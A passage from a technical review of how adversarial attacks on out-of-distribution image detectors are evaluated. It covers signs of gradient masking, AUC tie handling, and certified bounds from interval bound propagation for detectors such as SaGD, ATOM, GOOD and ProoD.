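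The claimed improvement is large. SaGD's AUC on CIFAR-10, averaged over clean images and five attacks, is 94.83%, compared with 87.36% for ATD. But the results for each attack show that the attacks hardly affected SaGD. In this table, $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are attacked. FAB and CW look for small perturbations that change the class label.

| Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR, CIFAR-10 (%) | AUC, CIFAR-100 (%) | FPR, CIFAR-100 (%) |
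|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.77 | 22.46 | 87.26 | 50.89 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 94.70 | 28.69 | 88.13 | 48.31 |
| Jitter | 95.05 | 26.43 | 88.15 | 47.63 |
| FAB | 94.68 | 28.99 | 87.88 | 49.08 |
| FGSM, one step | 92.99 | 37.19 | 86.78 | 52.51 |
| CW | 95.80 | 22.32 | 87.32 | 50.81 |

On CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks raised the detector's AUC. The perturbation ball always includes the unperturbed image, so the worst-case AUC cannot be higher than the clean AUC, and an attack that keeps the best point it has seen can never raise the AUC. These four attacks must have been optimizing for something other than a lower AUC.

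The attacks most likely aimed to change the class label, as such toolbox attacks usually do. Li and colleagues describe no attack that targets the nearest-neighbour distance. Changing the label of an in-distribution image may move its features from one class to another without taking them far from the training data. For an OOD image, the attack may push the features away from the closest class, which makes the image easier to detect.

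One variant of SaGD is an extreme example of this effect. When Li and colleagues trained the detector with PGD instead of Jitter, its clean AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 60.31%, barely better than chance, but its AUC under FGSM was 95.19%. They take this as a sign of notable robustness to that kind of attack. A better explanation is that the attack moved the scores in the wrong direction.

Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 had the same problem. Auto-PGD with 1,000 steps left SaGD at 94.50%, while a single FGSM step reduced it to 92.99%. For ATD, 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD left 85.36%, while 10 steps of ordinary PGD left 79.63%. More computation didn't help because the attacks were not aimed at the detector.

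SaGD's true robustness remains unmeasured, so none of this shows that SaGD is fragile. A proper test would be easy to set up with PGD, which could reduce the distance to the k-th neighbour for OOD images and increase it for in-distribution images. For an OOD image, an attacker could also choose a group of at least $k$ training images whose features lie close together and move the image's features towards theirs.

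### Claims and tests compared

The same questions apply to other recent designs. RODEO makes its training outliers with a text-guided image generator instead of taking them from a fixed collection. AROS treats the network's features as a dynamical system and trains it using Lyapunov stability theory, so that slightly perturbed features return to a stable point. This helps only if an attack cannot push the features out of the region from which they return, which an evaluator has to test by attacking the whole detector. ROSS, the newest detector in the table, adds random noise to the image.

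The AUCs below are percentages, given first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100. The ATD and SaGD figures are for attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. ACET and ATOM are the only detectors that outsiders tested with a stronger attack than the designers had used.

| Detector | Designers' result under attack | ε | Images attacked | Designers' attack | Test by others |
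|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET (version of Chen and colleagues) | 78.05 / 59.45 | 8/255 | OOD | PGD, 40 steps | At 0.01: 80.5–98.3 / 0.0–2.1 |
| ATOM | 88.94 / 88.03 | 8/255 | OOD | PGD, 40 steps | At 0.01: 8.6–40.0 / 0.2–15.0 |
| ATD | 69.3 / 55.3 | 8/255 | Both | PGD, 100 steps; also AutoAttack | At 8/255, with 10 steps: 79.63 / 66.18 |
| SaGD | 94.70 / 88.13 | 8/255 | Both | PGD, 10 steps; also Auto-PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, apparently none aimed at the detection score | None known |
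| ROSS | 54.32 / 43.94 | 8/255 | OOD (in-distribution separately) | PGD, 40 steps, on the score without the noise | None known |

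## Checking whether an attack was strong enough

Outsiders have re-tested only a few of the detectors whose designers claim robustness. For the rest, readers have to judge the attack from its published results. Anyone who can run the attack can also measure how well its search worked.

### Results that a strong attack should not give

An attacker who can use every image available to another attacker should reach scores at least as high. Athalye and colleagues list five results that contradict expectations of this kind and treat them as signs of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for these signs in every evaluation. Both papers are about classifiers, but the signs also apply to attacks that raise the scores of OOD images.

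One sign of a weak attack is that a single step works better than many steps. An iterative attack could take the same step and stop there, so it should never do worse. If it does, the search has probably got stuck at a local maximum or is maximizing the wrong function. The second problem probably explains why a single FGSM step beat Auto-PGD on SaGD. This sign does not appear if the score is exactly flat, because then neither attack moves the input.

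Random sampling should not beat a gradient attack either. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 points or more from the perturbation ball, and Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand for each of about a hundred images. For a detector, the evaluator keeps the highest score among the samples. Sampling can find large regions that the gradient attack missed, but not a rise in the score that appears only when thousands of pixels change together.

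A transfer attack or gradient-free attack that beats the white-box attack is a warning for the same reason.

A larger $\varepsilon$ should also help the attacker, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Gomes tested a classifier trained with Adversarial Interpolation. Doubling $\varepsilon$ from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%. PGD was indeed too weak, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 39.0% at 8/255.

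A curve that falls as $\varepsilon$ grows still doesn't prove that the attack is strong. The toy detector from the earlier sections, whose score starts to rise only when the pixel shifts add up to more than 3, shows why. If the same formula holds in larger balls and no pixel is close enough to black or white for clipping to matter, PGD with five uniform random starts gives these results.

| ε | Chance that one start reaches the slope | AUC the attack reports | True worst-case AUC |
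|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.15 | 0 |

The detector's actual AUC is already 0 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, although the reported curve looks like that of a detector with some robustness.

An evaluator can improve the attack by starting each search from the best image found in the next smaller ball. But this forces the curve downward, which hides the warning sign, so it is better to run the attacks independently first.

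### When the attacker has no limit

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the perturbation ball contains every valid image, so the attacker can replace a picture of a house number with the in-distribution photograph that the detector scores highest. The OOD input then scores at least as high as every in-distribution input in the test, which makes the worst-case AUC 0 and the FPR 100%. This is true of any deterministic detector, however good, because the attacked input has exactly the same pixels as the photograph.

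For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is already enough to turn any image into solid grey, which leaves the classifier guessing. The argument doesn't work for attacks on OOD images alone, because a detector may give grey a low score. But it does work if the attack perturbs both kinds of image, since

$$\min_{x'\in B(X,\,0.5)} s(x') \;\le\; s(\text{grey}) \;\le\; \max_{z'\in B(Z,\,0.5)} s(z').$$

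No in-distribution image can then be sure of scoring above any OOD image, and the AUC is 0.

When $\varepsilon$ is between 0.5 and 1, the ball contains every possible picture at reduced contrast. A radius of $(1+c)/2$ is enough to reach any picture with its contrast reduced to a fraction $c$ of the original, so at $\varepsilon = 0.75$ the attacker can use any in-distribution photograph at half contrast. If the detector accepts such low-contrast photographs, its AUC should be close to 0 well before $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.

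The search should start from the OOD image as usual, because starting from the pasted photograph would give an AUC of 0 without any searching and so would not test the attack. If the usual attack leaves the AUC well above 0, it has failed to find images that certainly exist.

Running an attack with no limit on the perturbation size catches only the worst failures, because an attack may succeed when large perturbations are allowed and still get stuck when only small ones are. Gomes identified six classifiers that seemed to mask their gradients and ran PGD on them without a limit. Accuracy fell to 0% on five of them and to 4% on the sixth, which was trained with Adversarial Interpolation.

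Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

### Measuring the search itself

For a detector, the most useful measurement is probably the percentage of OOD images at which the gradient is exactly zero, counted separately for the original images and for each kind of starting point. Bitterwolf and colleagues don't report this percentage for their MNIST detectors, so it is hard to tell how much their results depend on the special starting points.

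Comparing the gradients of the score and the logits can help explain a zero gradient. If only the score has a zero gradient, the cause is rounding or saturation. If the logits have one too, a layer has probably switched off. Counting zero gradients misses gradients that are misleading but not zero, and a zero gradient alone does not prove gradient masking.

A plot of the best score against the number of steps shows whether the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but mention cases that needed a million. Curves for single images are more informative than an average, which may combine images that reached a high score immediately with images whose score never improved.

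If five restarts of an attack end at very different scores, more restarts will probably find higher ones. If they all end at the same low score, the attack may have found the true maximum, or every restart may have failed in the same way. When $n$ independent restarts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per restart is below about $3/n$. After a thousand failures, the success rate could still be 0.3%, and an attacker who needs only one success could keep restarting until one works.

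*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) lists such problems, with an indicator and a remedy for each. It separates failures due to the loss surface, such as masked gradients, from failures in the way the attack optimizes. In one failure of the second kind, the attack finds a successful image along the way but returns the last image it tried. The paper found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The indicator for this fault is 1 for an input if the last image fails although an earlier one succeeded, and 0 otherwise.

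When attacking a detector, the evaluator can compare the score at the last step with the highest score at any step. If an OOD image scores 0.05, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.30 over four steps, the evaluator should report 0.85. This check cannot find high-scoring images that the attack never tried.

The same paper notes that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a successful adversarial example. This could badly distort an AUC. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the attack raises an OOD image's score from 0.1 to 0.7. Because 0.7 is below the threshold, AutoAttack returns the original image and the AUC calculation uses 0.1, even though some in-distribution images may score below 0.7.

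### Metrics for misleading gradients

Gomes looked for metrics that measure the extent of masking without a custom attack. Two worked best on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and from ten steps of PGD. It is close to 1 if the first gradient points toward the final result. The second, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at consecutive PGD steps. It is low if the attack keeps changing direction.

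The table gives both metrics and the accuracies at 8/255. Gradient clipping limits the size of weight updates in training. Feature Scatter is another published defence.

| Classifier | One step (%) | PGD, 25 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | One-step/PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
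| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

For Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, the metrics reveal more than comparing one step with 25. PGD does only slightly better than a single step on both, so that comparison doesn't reveal the problem, but AutoAttack removes almost half of the remaining accuracy. The two similarities are clearly lower than for the classifier trained against PGD. But they are lowest for the undefended network, so a low value alone doesn't identify a masked defence. Gomes also warns that the values depend on the architecture and should be compared with those of a robust network of the same design.

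These metrics are suited to detecting gradients that point the wrong way, but they can fail completely on a flat detector, where the gradient is zero. If PGD starts at the original image, both perturbations are zero and their cosine similarity is undefined. If it starts at a random point, it stays there, so the total perturbation is the same at every step and the collinearity is exactly 1, the best possible value.

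Two of Gomes's other metrics have the same problem. In one, large gradients count as a sign of masking, and the other measures how far the network departs from a straight-line approximation. Where the score is exactly constant, the gradient is zero and the straight-line approximation is perfect, so neither metric indicates masking. An evaluator should therefore count the zero gradients first and calculate these metrics only for the remaining images.

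### Planting a weakness

An attack can also be tested on a model that certainly has a weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for every newly invented attack, using models that others have broken or that the evaluator has deliberately built to be insecure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) instead plants the weakness in the defended network itself. For each test image, the procedure is roughly as follows:

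1. Keep the part of the network that computes features, but not its final linear layer.
2. Sample points inside the perturbation ball and on its boundary.
3. Train a new linear layer that separates the two groups, so that the ball contains points known to count as successes.
4. Run the attack on the modified network and record whether it finds a success.
5. Run a random search on the same network for comparison.

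A good attack should succeed on nearly every image. The random search shows how hard the task was. If the random search also succeeds on most images, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

The paper has a version of its test for classifiers protected by a detector of adversarial examples. The attack must first find a successful image that the detector does not flag. A second run reverses the detector's answers, so the attack must find a successful image that the detector normally flags. Given the same planted layer and random choices, an attack that ignores the detector would return the same image in both runs, so it could pass only one of the two tests for each starting image.

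The idea should transfer to OOD detectors. One could keep the features, train a new linear score that is low near the OOD image and high at selected boundary points, and check whether the attack reaches the high scores. But this is impossible where it would be most useful, when a layer has switched off at all the sampled points, because they then have identical features and no linear layer can separate them. In the toy detector, practically every random boundary point leaves the hidden unit at zero. If the new score can't be built, that is at least a warning that the features are flat at those points.

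An attack that passes the test may still miss the network's real weaknesses, which may be harder to reach than the planted ones. The test also replaces the original logits, so it cannot detect softmax saturation or a search aimed at the wrong class.

### Diagnosing the retrained ATOM detector

Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM and ACET on CIFAR-10 with their own architecture, a radius of 0.01, and shrunken photographs from OpenImages as outliers. The results, again in percent and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, vary widely between datasets.

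| OOD images | ATOM, clean | ATOM, attacked | ACET, clean | ACET, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| iSUN | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 10.4 |
| LSUN, cropped | 77.3 | 12.1 | 89.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| LSUN classrooms, shrunk | 79.8 | 20.1 | 89.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Places365 | 82.6 | 22.0 | 88.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| OpenImages, test set | 73.4 | 22.3 | 81.7 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

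Meinke and colleagues call this surprising, especially the low values on OpenImages, and give no explanation.

The OpenImages result is easier to explain. Even without an attack, ATOM reaches only 73.4% there, less than the undefended network (84.0%) and much less than outlier exposure trained on the same collection (99.7%). ATOM did not learn to detect even ordinary test images from its own source of outliers, so its failure to detect attacked ones is unsurprising.

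The 98.4% on resized LSUN is harder to explain. The attack was not too weak in general, since it brought the same network down to 12.1% on cropped LSUN. The pictures' subject isn't the reason either, because cropped LSUN and Places365 also show scenes. Shrinking alone doesn't explain it, since the classroom pictures are shrunken LSUN photographs too.

One remaining possibility is that the method used to resize these images left a fine pattern that the network learned to detect. This would explain why even the clean AUC is 100.0% on resized LSUN and about 80% on the classrooms, a gap that gradient masking cannot produce. If the pattern changes pixels by much more than 0.01, the attack could not erase it, and the robustness would be real. The undefended network slightly supports this idea, since it also keeps a somewhat higher AUC on resized LSUN and iSUN than on the other photographs.

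The other possibility is masking on these two datasets. A clean AUC of 100.0% suggests that the images lie far inside the region the detector treats as OOD, where its score is most likely to be flat or saturated. A flat score could affect both ATOM and ACET. Saturation of ATOM's extra class cannot be the whole explanation, because ACET shows the same pattern and has no extra class. Resized images are not hard to attack on every network. The released ATOM network showed the opposite pattern under its designers' attack, losing much of its AUC on resized LSUN but holding up on cropped LSUN.

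A resizing pattern seems the best explanation for the clean results. For the attacked results, the published numbers do not settle whether it makes the detector robust or merely moves the images into a flat region. Three fairly cheap tests would help:

- Shrink the original LSUN photographs again with the method used for the classrooms. If the clean AUC falls from 100% to about 80%, the resizing was the cue.
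- Count the zero gradients on resized and cropped LSUN, for the score and for the logits.
- Repeat the attack with a logit objective and larger values of $\varepsilon$. On SVHN, increasing $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 lowered this network's AUC from 24.1% to 1.5%, and on smooth noise from 73.2% to 9.6%, but Meinke and colleagues did not report the larger radius for resized LSUN.

Until someone runs such tests, the 98.4% is only an upper bound. The result also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. A paper that tested this network only on resized LSUN and iSUN would report an average of 98.6%, while one that used only cropped LSUN and OpenImages would report 17.2%.

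### How ties distort the AUC

Standard software gives half credit for ties when computing AUC, so a detector that gives every input the same score has an AUC of 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues' conservative AUC counts ties as failures, so the same detector gets 0. The difference between the two measures is half the share of tied pairs, so publishing both shows how common ties are.

ROWL, the detector with a yes-or-no score that Chen and colleagues attacked, is an extreme case. Let $a$ be the share of in-distribution inputs it accepts and $b$ the share of OOD inputs it accepts. A pair is correct with probability $a(1-b)$ and tied with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, which gives

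$$\mathrm{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b).$$

If the yes-or-no score is the reason for ROWL's AUC of 49.49% under attack, the same $a$ must fit all the published results, because the attacks change only the OOD images. It does so on CIFAR-10:

| Test | FPR, b (%) | Published AUC (%) | Implied a (%) | Conservative AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.03 | 86.96 | 98.95 | 74.2 |
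| Worst of 75 corruptions | 94.34 | 52.31 | 98.96 | 5.6 |
| PGD | 99.98 | 49.49 | 98.96 | 0.02 |
| Corruption, then PGD | 100.00 | 49.48 | 98.96 | 0.00 |

This confirms the explanation. Under PGD, almost 99% of the pairs are ties in which ROWL accepts both images. In the same paper, outlier exposure has an AUC of 0.34% under PGD, so ROWL looks far more robust by AUC. But both detectors accept more than 99.9% of the attacked images.

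Rounding can also cause ties in detectors with continuous scores. Suppose an attack raises the MSP of every OOD image to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and 60% of in-distribution images also have an MSP of exactly 1. The standard AUC is then 30%, and the conservative AUC is 0. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no difference between the two AUCs for the detectors in their paper, but they had seen limited precision make scores indistinguishable in other models.

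### What a report of an attack should state

Carlini and colleagues ask for all the attacks and their settings, the code, and the exact model that produced the results. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of similar ones. For a detector, a useful report would include:

- the detection score, the value of $\varepsilon$, and whether the attack perturbs OOD images, in-distribution images or both;
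- the function that each attack maximizes, its steps, step sizes, starting points and restarts, and whether it keeps the best point or the last;
- the attack used in training, so that readers can see how much the test attack differs from it;
- the clean AUC, attacked AUC and FPR for every OOD dataset separately, with the number of images;
- the AUC for each attack alone and for the highest score per image over all attacks;
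- the treatment of ties;
- the share of images with a zero gradient at each kind of starting point, and the AUC at several values of $\varepsilon$, up to one where it reaches 0.

The AUC is less precise when it is measured on fewer OOD images. It is the average, over those images, of the share of in-distribution images that score above each one. Each share is between 0 and 1, so with $n$ OOD images and an AUC of $A$, the standard error from sampling the OOD images is at most $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. For ATOM's AUC of 20.1% on 300 classroom pictures, that is up to 2.3 percentage points, so small differences between detectors on this dataset mean little.

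Meinke and colleagues provide most of these details, including the starting points, the FPR, the code and a definition of the AUC that gives no credit for ties. They do not report results for each attack separately or the share of zero gradients, which would have helped explain the 98.4% on resized LSUN.

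## Certified bounds and what they reveal about attacks

Even a carefully checked attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. A lower bound requires a proof that no point in the perturbation ball scores above some limit. For small networks, a program can calculate such a limit directly from the weights, without searching the ball.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take anywhere in the ball. It starts with the pixels, whose limits are

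$$l^{(0)} = \max(x-\varepsilon,\,0), \qquad u^{(0)} = \min(x+\varepsilon,\,1).$$

Suppose the next layer computes $\sigma(Wz+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. A unit in this layer is largest when its inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and its inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. Let $W_+$ be the matrix $W$ with the negative entries set to zero, and $W_-$ the matrix with the positive entries set to zero. The new limits are then

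$$u^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W_+u^{(k-1)} + W_-l^{(k-1)} + b\big), \qquad l^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W_+l^{(k-1)} + W_-u^{(k-1)} + b\big).$$

The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the bounds on its output. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the score and takes only as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

The calculation takes five lines for the toy detector, whose score rises only once the pixel shifts add up to more than 3.

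| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pixel shifts, $r$ | −30.72 | 30.72 |
| Input to the hidden unit, $r-3$ | −33.72 | 27.72 |
| Output of the hidden unit, $h$ | 0 | 27.72 |
| $-3 + 0.25h$ | −3 | 3.93 |
| Score | 0.047 | 0.98 |

PGD found nothing above 0.047 on this detector, even with a million restarts. IBP uses neither gradients nor starting points, so the flat region doesn't affect it. The gap between 0.047 and IBP's bound of 0.98 means the attack may have missed a higher-scoring image. That is easy to check here, because $r$ is highest when every pixel is raised by 0.01, and the detector gives that image a score of 0.98.

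If the hidden unit switched on at $r = 31$ instead, its input could not exceed −0.28. Its output would always be 0 and the limit on the score would be 0.047, which would prove that the detector is robust in this ball. PGD gives the same result on both detectors, but their IBP bounds differ.

A high limit does not prove that a detector is weak, though. Suppose we add a second hidden unit identical to the first, with an output weight of −0.25. The two units always cancel, so the score is 0.047 everywhere. But IBP treats them as if they could vary independently, so it combines the highest output of one with the lowest output of the other and again gets 0.98. Such errors tend to grow from layer to layer, so IBP usually gives useless limits for deep networks trained in the ordinary way.

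### GOOD trains on the limits

The limits become much more useful if training pushes them down. Bitterwolf and colleagues do this in GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. For every pair of classes, IBP gives an upper limit $D_{kl}$ on the logit difference $f_k - f_l$ within the ball. Since $p_k = 1/\sum_l e^{-(f_k-f_l)}$, the confidence cannot exceed

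$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-D_{kl}}}.$$

If all the $D_{kl}$ are zero, this limit is $1/K$, the lowest confidence possible. The method bounds each logit difference directly, using the difference between the two classes' output weights, because subtracting separate limits for the two logits would lose any cancellation in the last layer.

Early in training, the limits can be enormous. GOOD therefore minimizes

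$$\log\big(\tfrac12 D_{\max}^2 + 1\big)$$

on the auxiliary outliers, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest $D_{kl}$. A $D_{\max}$ of 1,000 contributes only 13.1 to the loss, while a small one contributes about $D_{\max}^2/2$. Training also increases $\varepsilon$ and the weight of this term gradually, because otherwise the network may collapse to uniform predictions for every image.

On CIFAR-10 there is a further difficulty. Even after filtering, the 80 Million Tiny Images collection contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around those pictures also lowers the confidence on real in-distribution images. The authors therefore train versions that apply the limit only to the easier outliers in each batch. GOOD₈₀ applies it to the 80% with the smallest loss and trains on the rest without perturbation. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the results (in percent)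 are:

| Version | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₀ | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₄₀ | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

GOOD₁₀₀ has the best guarantee, but its AUC on unperturbed images is lower than the 84.3% of an ordinary network of the same design.

### ProoD leaves the proof to a small network

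GOOD has to bound the whole classifier, which restricts it to fairly shallow designs. In ProoD, Meinke and colleagues avoid this restriction by adding a separate five-layer network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is in-distribution. Let $c_k(x)$ be the classifier's probability for class $k$. The combined probability is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

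If the discriminator is sure that an image is OOD, all classes get the same probability. The limit on the confidence follows from the fact that $c_k$ cannot exceed 1:

$$p_k(x) \le q(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K} = \frac1K + \frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x).$$

The right side rises with $q$, so if IBP shows that $q$ is at most $\bar q$ in the ball, the confidence there is at most $\frac1K + \frac{K-1}{K}\bar q$. With ten classes and $\bar q = 0.2$, that bound is 0.28. It holds even if the attacker completely controls the classifier's output, so the classifier can be any network, however deep.

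The discriminator computes $q = \sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function and $g$ is the network's output. Its training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_r \log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac1M\sum_s \log\big(1+e^{\bar g(z_s)}\big),$$

where $x_r$ are in-distribution images, $z_s$ are outliers, and $\bar g$ is the IBP limit on $g$. This takes one limit per outlier, where GOOD needs one for every pair of classes. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier inside the combined formula with outlier exposure. They also tried attaching the discriminator to a finished classifier. With animal classes from ImageNet as in-distribution data and flowers as OOD data, this gave a guaranteed AUC of 50.1%, compared with 57.5% when they trained the classifier with the discriminator in place.

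A low $q$ also caps the confidence on in-distribution images, which hurts clean detection. To counter this, the method adds a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ before training the classifier. The value used for CIFAR-10, $\Delta = 3$, multiplies the odds $q/(1-q)$ by about 20. To see how this affects the guarantee, suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an in-distribution image a probability of 0.8 for its top class.

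| | No shift | $\Delta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ for the in-distribution image | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Confidence for the in-distribution image | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Limit $\bar q$ for an OOD image | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Limit on the confidence for the OOD image | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Adding the shift removes the guarantee that the in-distribution image in this pair scores higher. The authors tried shifts from 0 to 6 and chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC among those that beat outlier exposure on held-out auxiliary images. If none beat it, they chose the shift with the best clean AUC.

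ProoD has another guarantee for inputs far outside the range of real images. Training keeps the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative, and the ReLU outputs they multiply are never negative. If an input moves in a direction that keeps at least one of those outputs growing, $g$ falls without limit and the confidence approaches $1/K$.

### Auditing an attack

When the adversarial and guaranteed AUC are close, the attack must have been nearly as strong as possible. On the twelve pairs of datasets in ProoD's main results, the two differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data, for example, the attacks lowered the AUC to 54.1%, and the guaranteed AUC is 53.3%. No attack on those images at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can therefore lower the AUC by more than another 0.8 points, which none of the checks in the previous section can establish.

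On uniform noise, the same attacks on the same network left an AUC of 94.7%, while the guaranteed AUC is only 35.0%. Either the attacks were weak or the bound is loose. Meinke and colleagues take the gap as a hint that a stronger attack might succeed. Their results for the separate parts of the detector help narrow down the cause. The table gives AUCs in percent for CIFAR-10. The outlier-exposure network has the same design as ProoD's classifier.

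| OOD images | Outlier exposure, attacked | Discriminator alone, guaranteed / attacked | ProoD, guaranteed / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0 | 65.6 / 66.4 | 53.3 / 54.1 |
| LSUN classrooms | 2.7 | 71.5 / 72.3 | 58.3 / 59.7 |
| Textures | 13.8 | 69.9 / 70.5 | 57.6 / 63.1 |
| Uniform noise | 98.2 | 46.7 / 46.7 | 35.0 / 94.7 |

The uncertainty must come from the classifier, because the discriminator's two figures on uniform noise are equal to one decimal place, which means that its bound is tight and the attack on it works. ProoD's guarantee assumes that an attacker can make the classifier completely confident at the same point where $q$ is highest. That assumption is nearly right on SVHN, because the attacks easily defeat an outlier-exposure network there, but they hardly affect one on uniform noise. Either classifiers stay unconfident near noise, in which case the 35.0% is too pessimistic,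 or the attacks on the classifier got stuck, in which case the 94.7% is too high. A useful next test would be to start from the image with the highest $q$ and attack the classifier's log-odds, one class at a time.

A successful audit on one network is weak evidence that the same attack will work well on another. Meinke and colleagues also ran their attacks on versions of GOOD they had retrained. The gaps were 1.0 to 2.0 points for GOOD₁₀₀ but 10.0 to 33.4 for GOOD₈₀. The difficulty of choosing which class to attack can't fully explain the larger gaps, since the attacker faces the same choice with GOOD₁₀₀. Perhaps GOOD₁₀₀ is so unconfident near outliers that there is little for an attack to find.

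The retrained ATOM network kept a suspicious 98.4% on resized LSUN images. In the audit, the attacks came within 1.5 points of ProoD's guarantee on the same dataset, so the images themselves don't make the attacks fail. If gradient masking explains ATOM's result, the masking must come from ATOM's network.

### Bounds for networks that nobody trained to be verifiable

Most detectors have a guaranteed AUC of 0 because IBP can't prove anything useful about them. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs more computation but sometimes can. It allows the values in neighbouring layers to be inconsistent, but adds a penalty for the inconsistency. Any choice of penalty functions gives a valid upper limit on the confidence, so an optimizer can search for the lowest limit.

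They applied it to networks with random weights or with units that switch off at random, and averaged the softmax probabilities over this randomness. The table compares the resulting guarantees with those from simpler layer-by-layer bounds. The MLP (a small fully connected network) and LeNet separate handwritten digits from letters, and VGG-64 separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

| Network | ε | Guaranteed AUC, simpler bounds (%) | Guaranteed AUC, new method (%) | Adversarial AUC (%) |
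|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| MLP | 0.03 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 88.6 |
| MLP | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| LeNet | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| LeNet | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| VGG-64 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

Going from 0 to 29.5% is real progress, but for VGG-64 it took about seven minutes per image and covers only a quarter of one brightness level.

The gaps are too wide to show how good the bounds are, and at least part of the MLP's gap comes from a weak attack. The MLP's adversarial AUC rises from 86.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 88.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but the true worst-case AUC cannot rise as the ball grows. The worst-case AUC at 0.05 is therefore at most 86.9%, and the attack there missed perturbations that the attack at 0.01 found, unless the network's randomness explains the difference.

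Meinke and colleagues cite this work as verifying ACET models, but its tables include a network trained with CEDA and none trained with ACET. For the CEDA network on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the simpler bounds guarantee an AUC of at least 5.4%, and the new method guarantees at least 23.2%. The higher figure assumes a weaker attacker, who chooses a distribution of random noise and cannot set each pixel, so it is not a bound for the attacks discussed here. ACET's high adversarial AUC on CIFAR-10 still has no useful guarantee.

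### Which comparisons prove something

Suppose attacks leave detector A with an AUC of 80% and detector B with 60%. It is tempting to call A more robust, but both figures are upper bounds. If the attack on A got stuck, A's true worst case could be 10% and B's 60%. Two guaranteed AUCs can't rank the detectors either, since the lower one may just come from a looser proof. What does settle the matter is a guarantee for A that exceeds the adversarial AUC of B:

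$$\mathrm{WCAUC}_A \ge \mathrm{GAUC}_A > \mathrm{AAUC}_B \ge \mathrm{WCAUC}_B.$$

This works even if the attack on B was poor, because a better attack could only lower B's figure. Both detectors have to be evaluated on the same images at the same $\varepsilon$.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use this argument to claim that GOOD is provably better than outlier exposure and CEDA in the worst case. They used seven OOD test sets, including those in the appendix, for each of three in-distribution datasets. The claim holds up well on two of the three.

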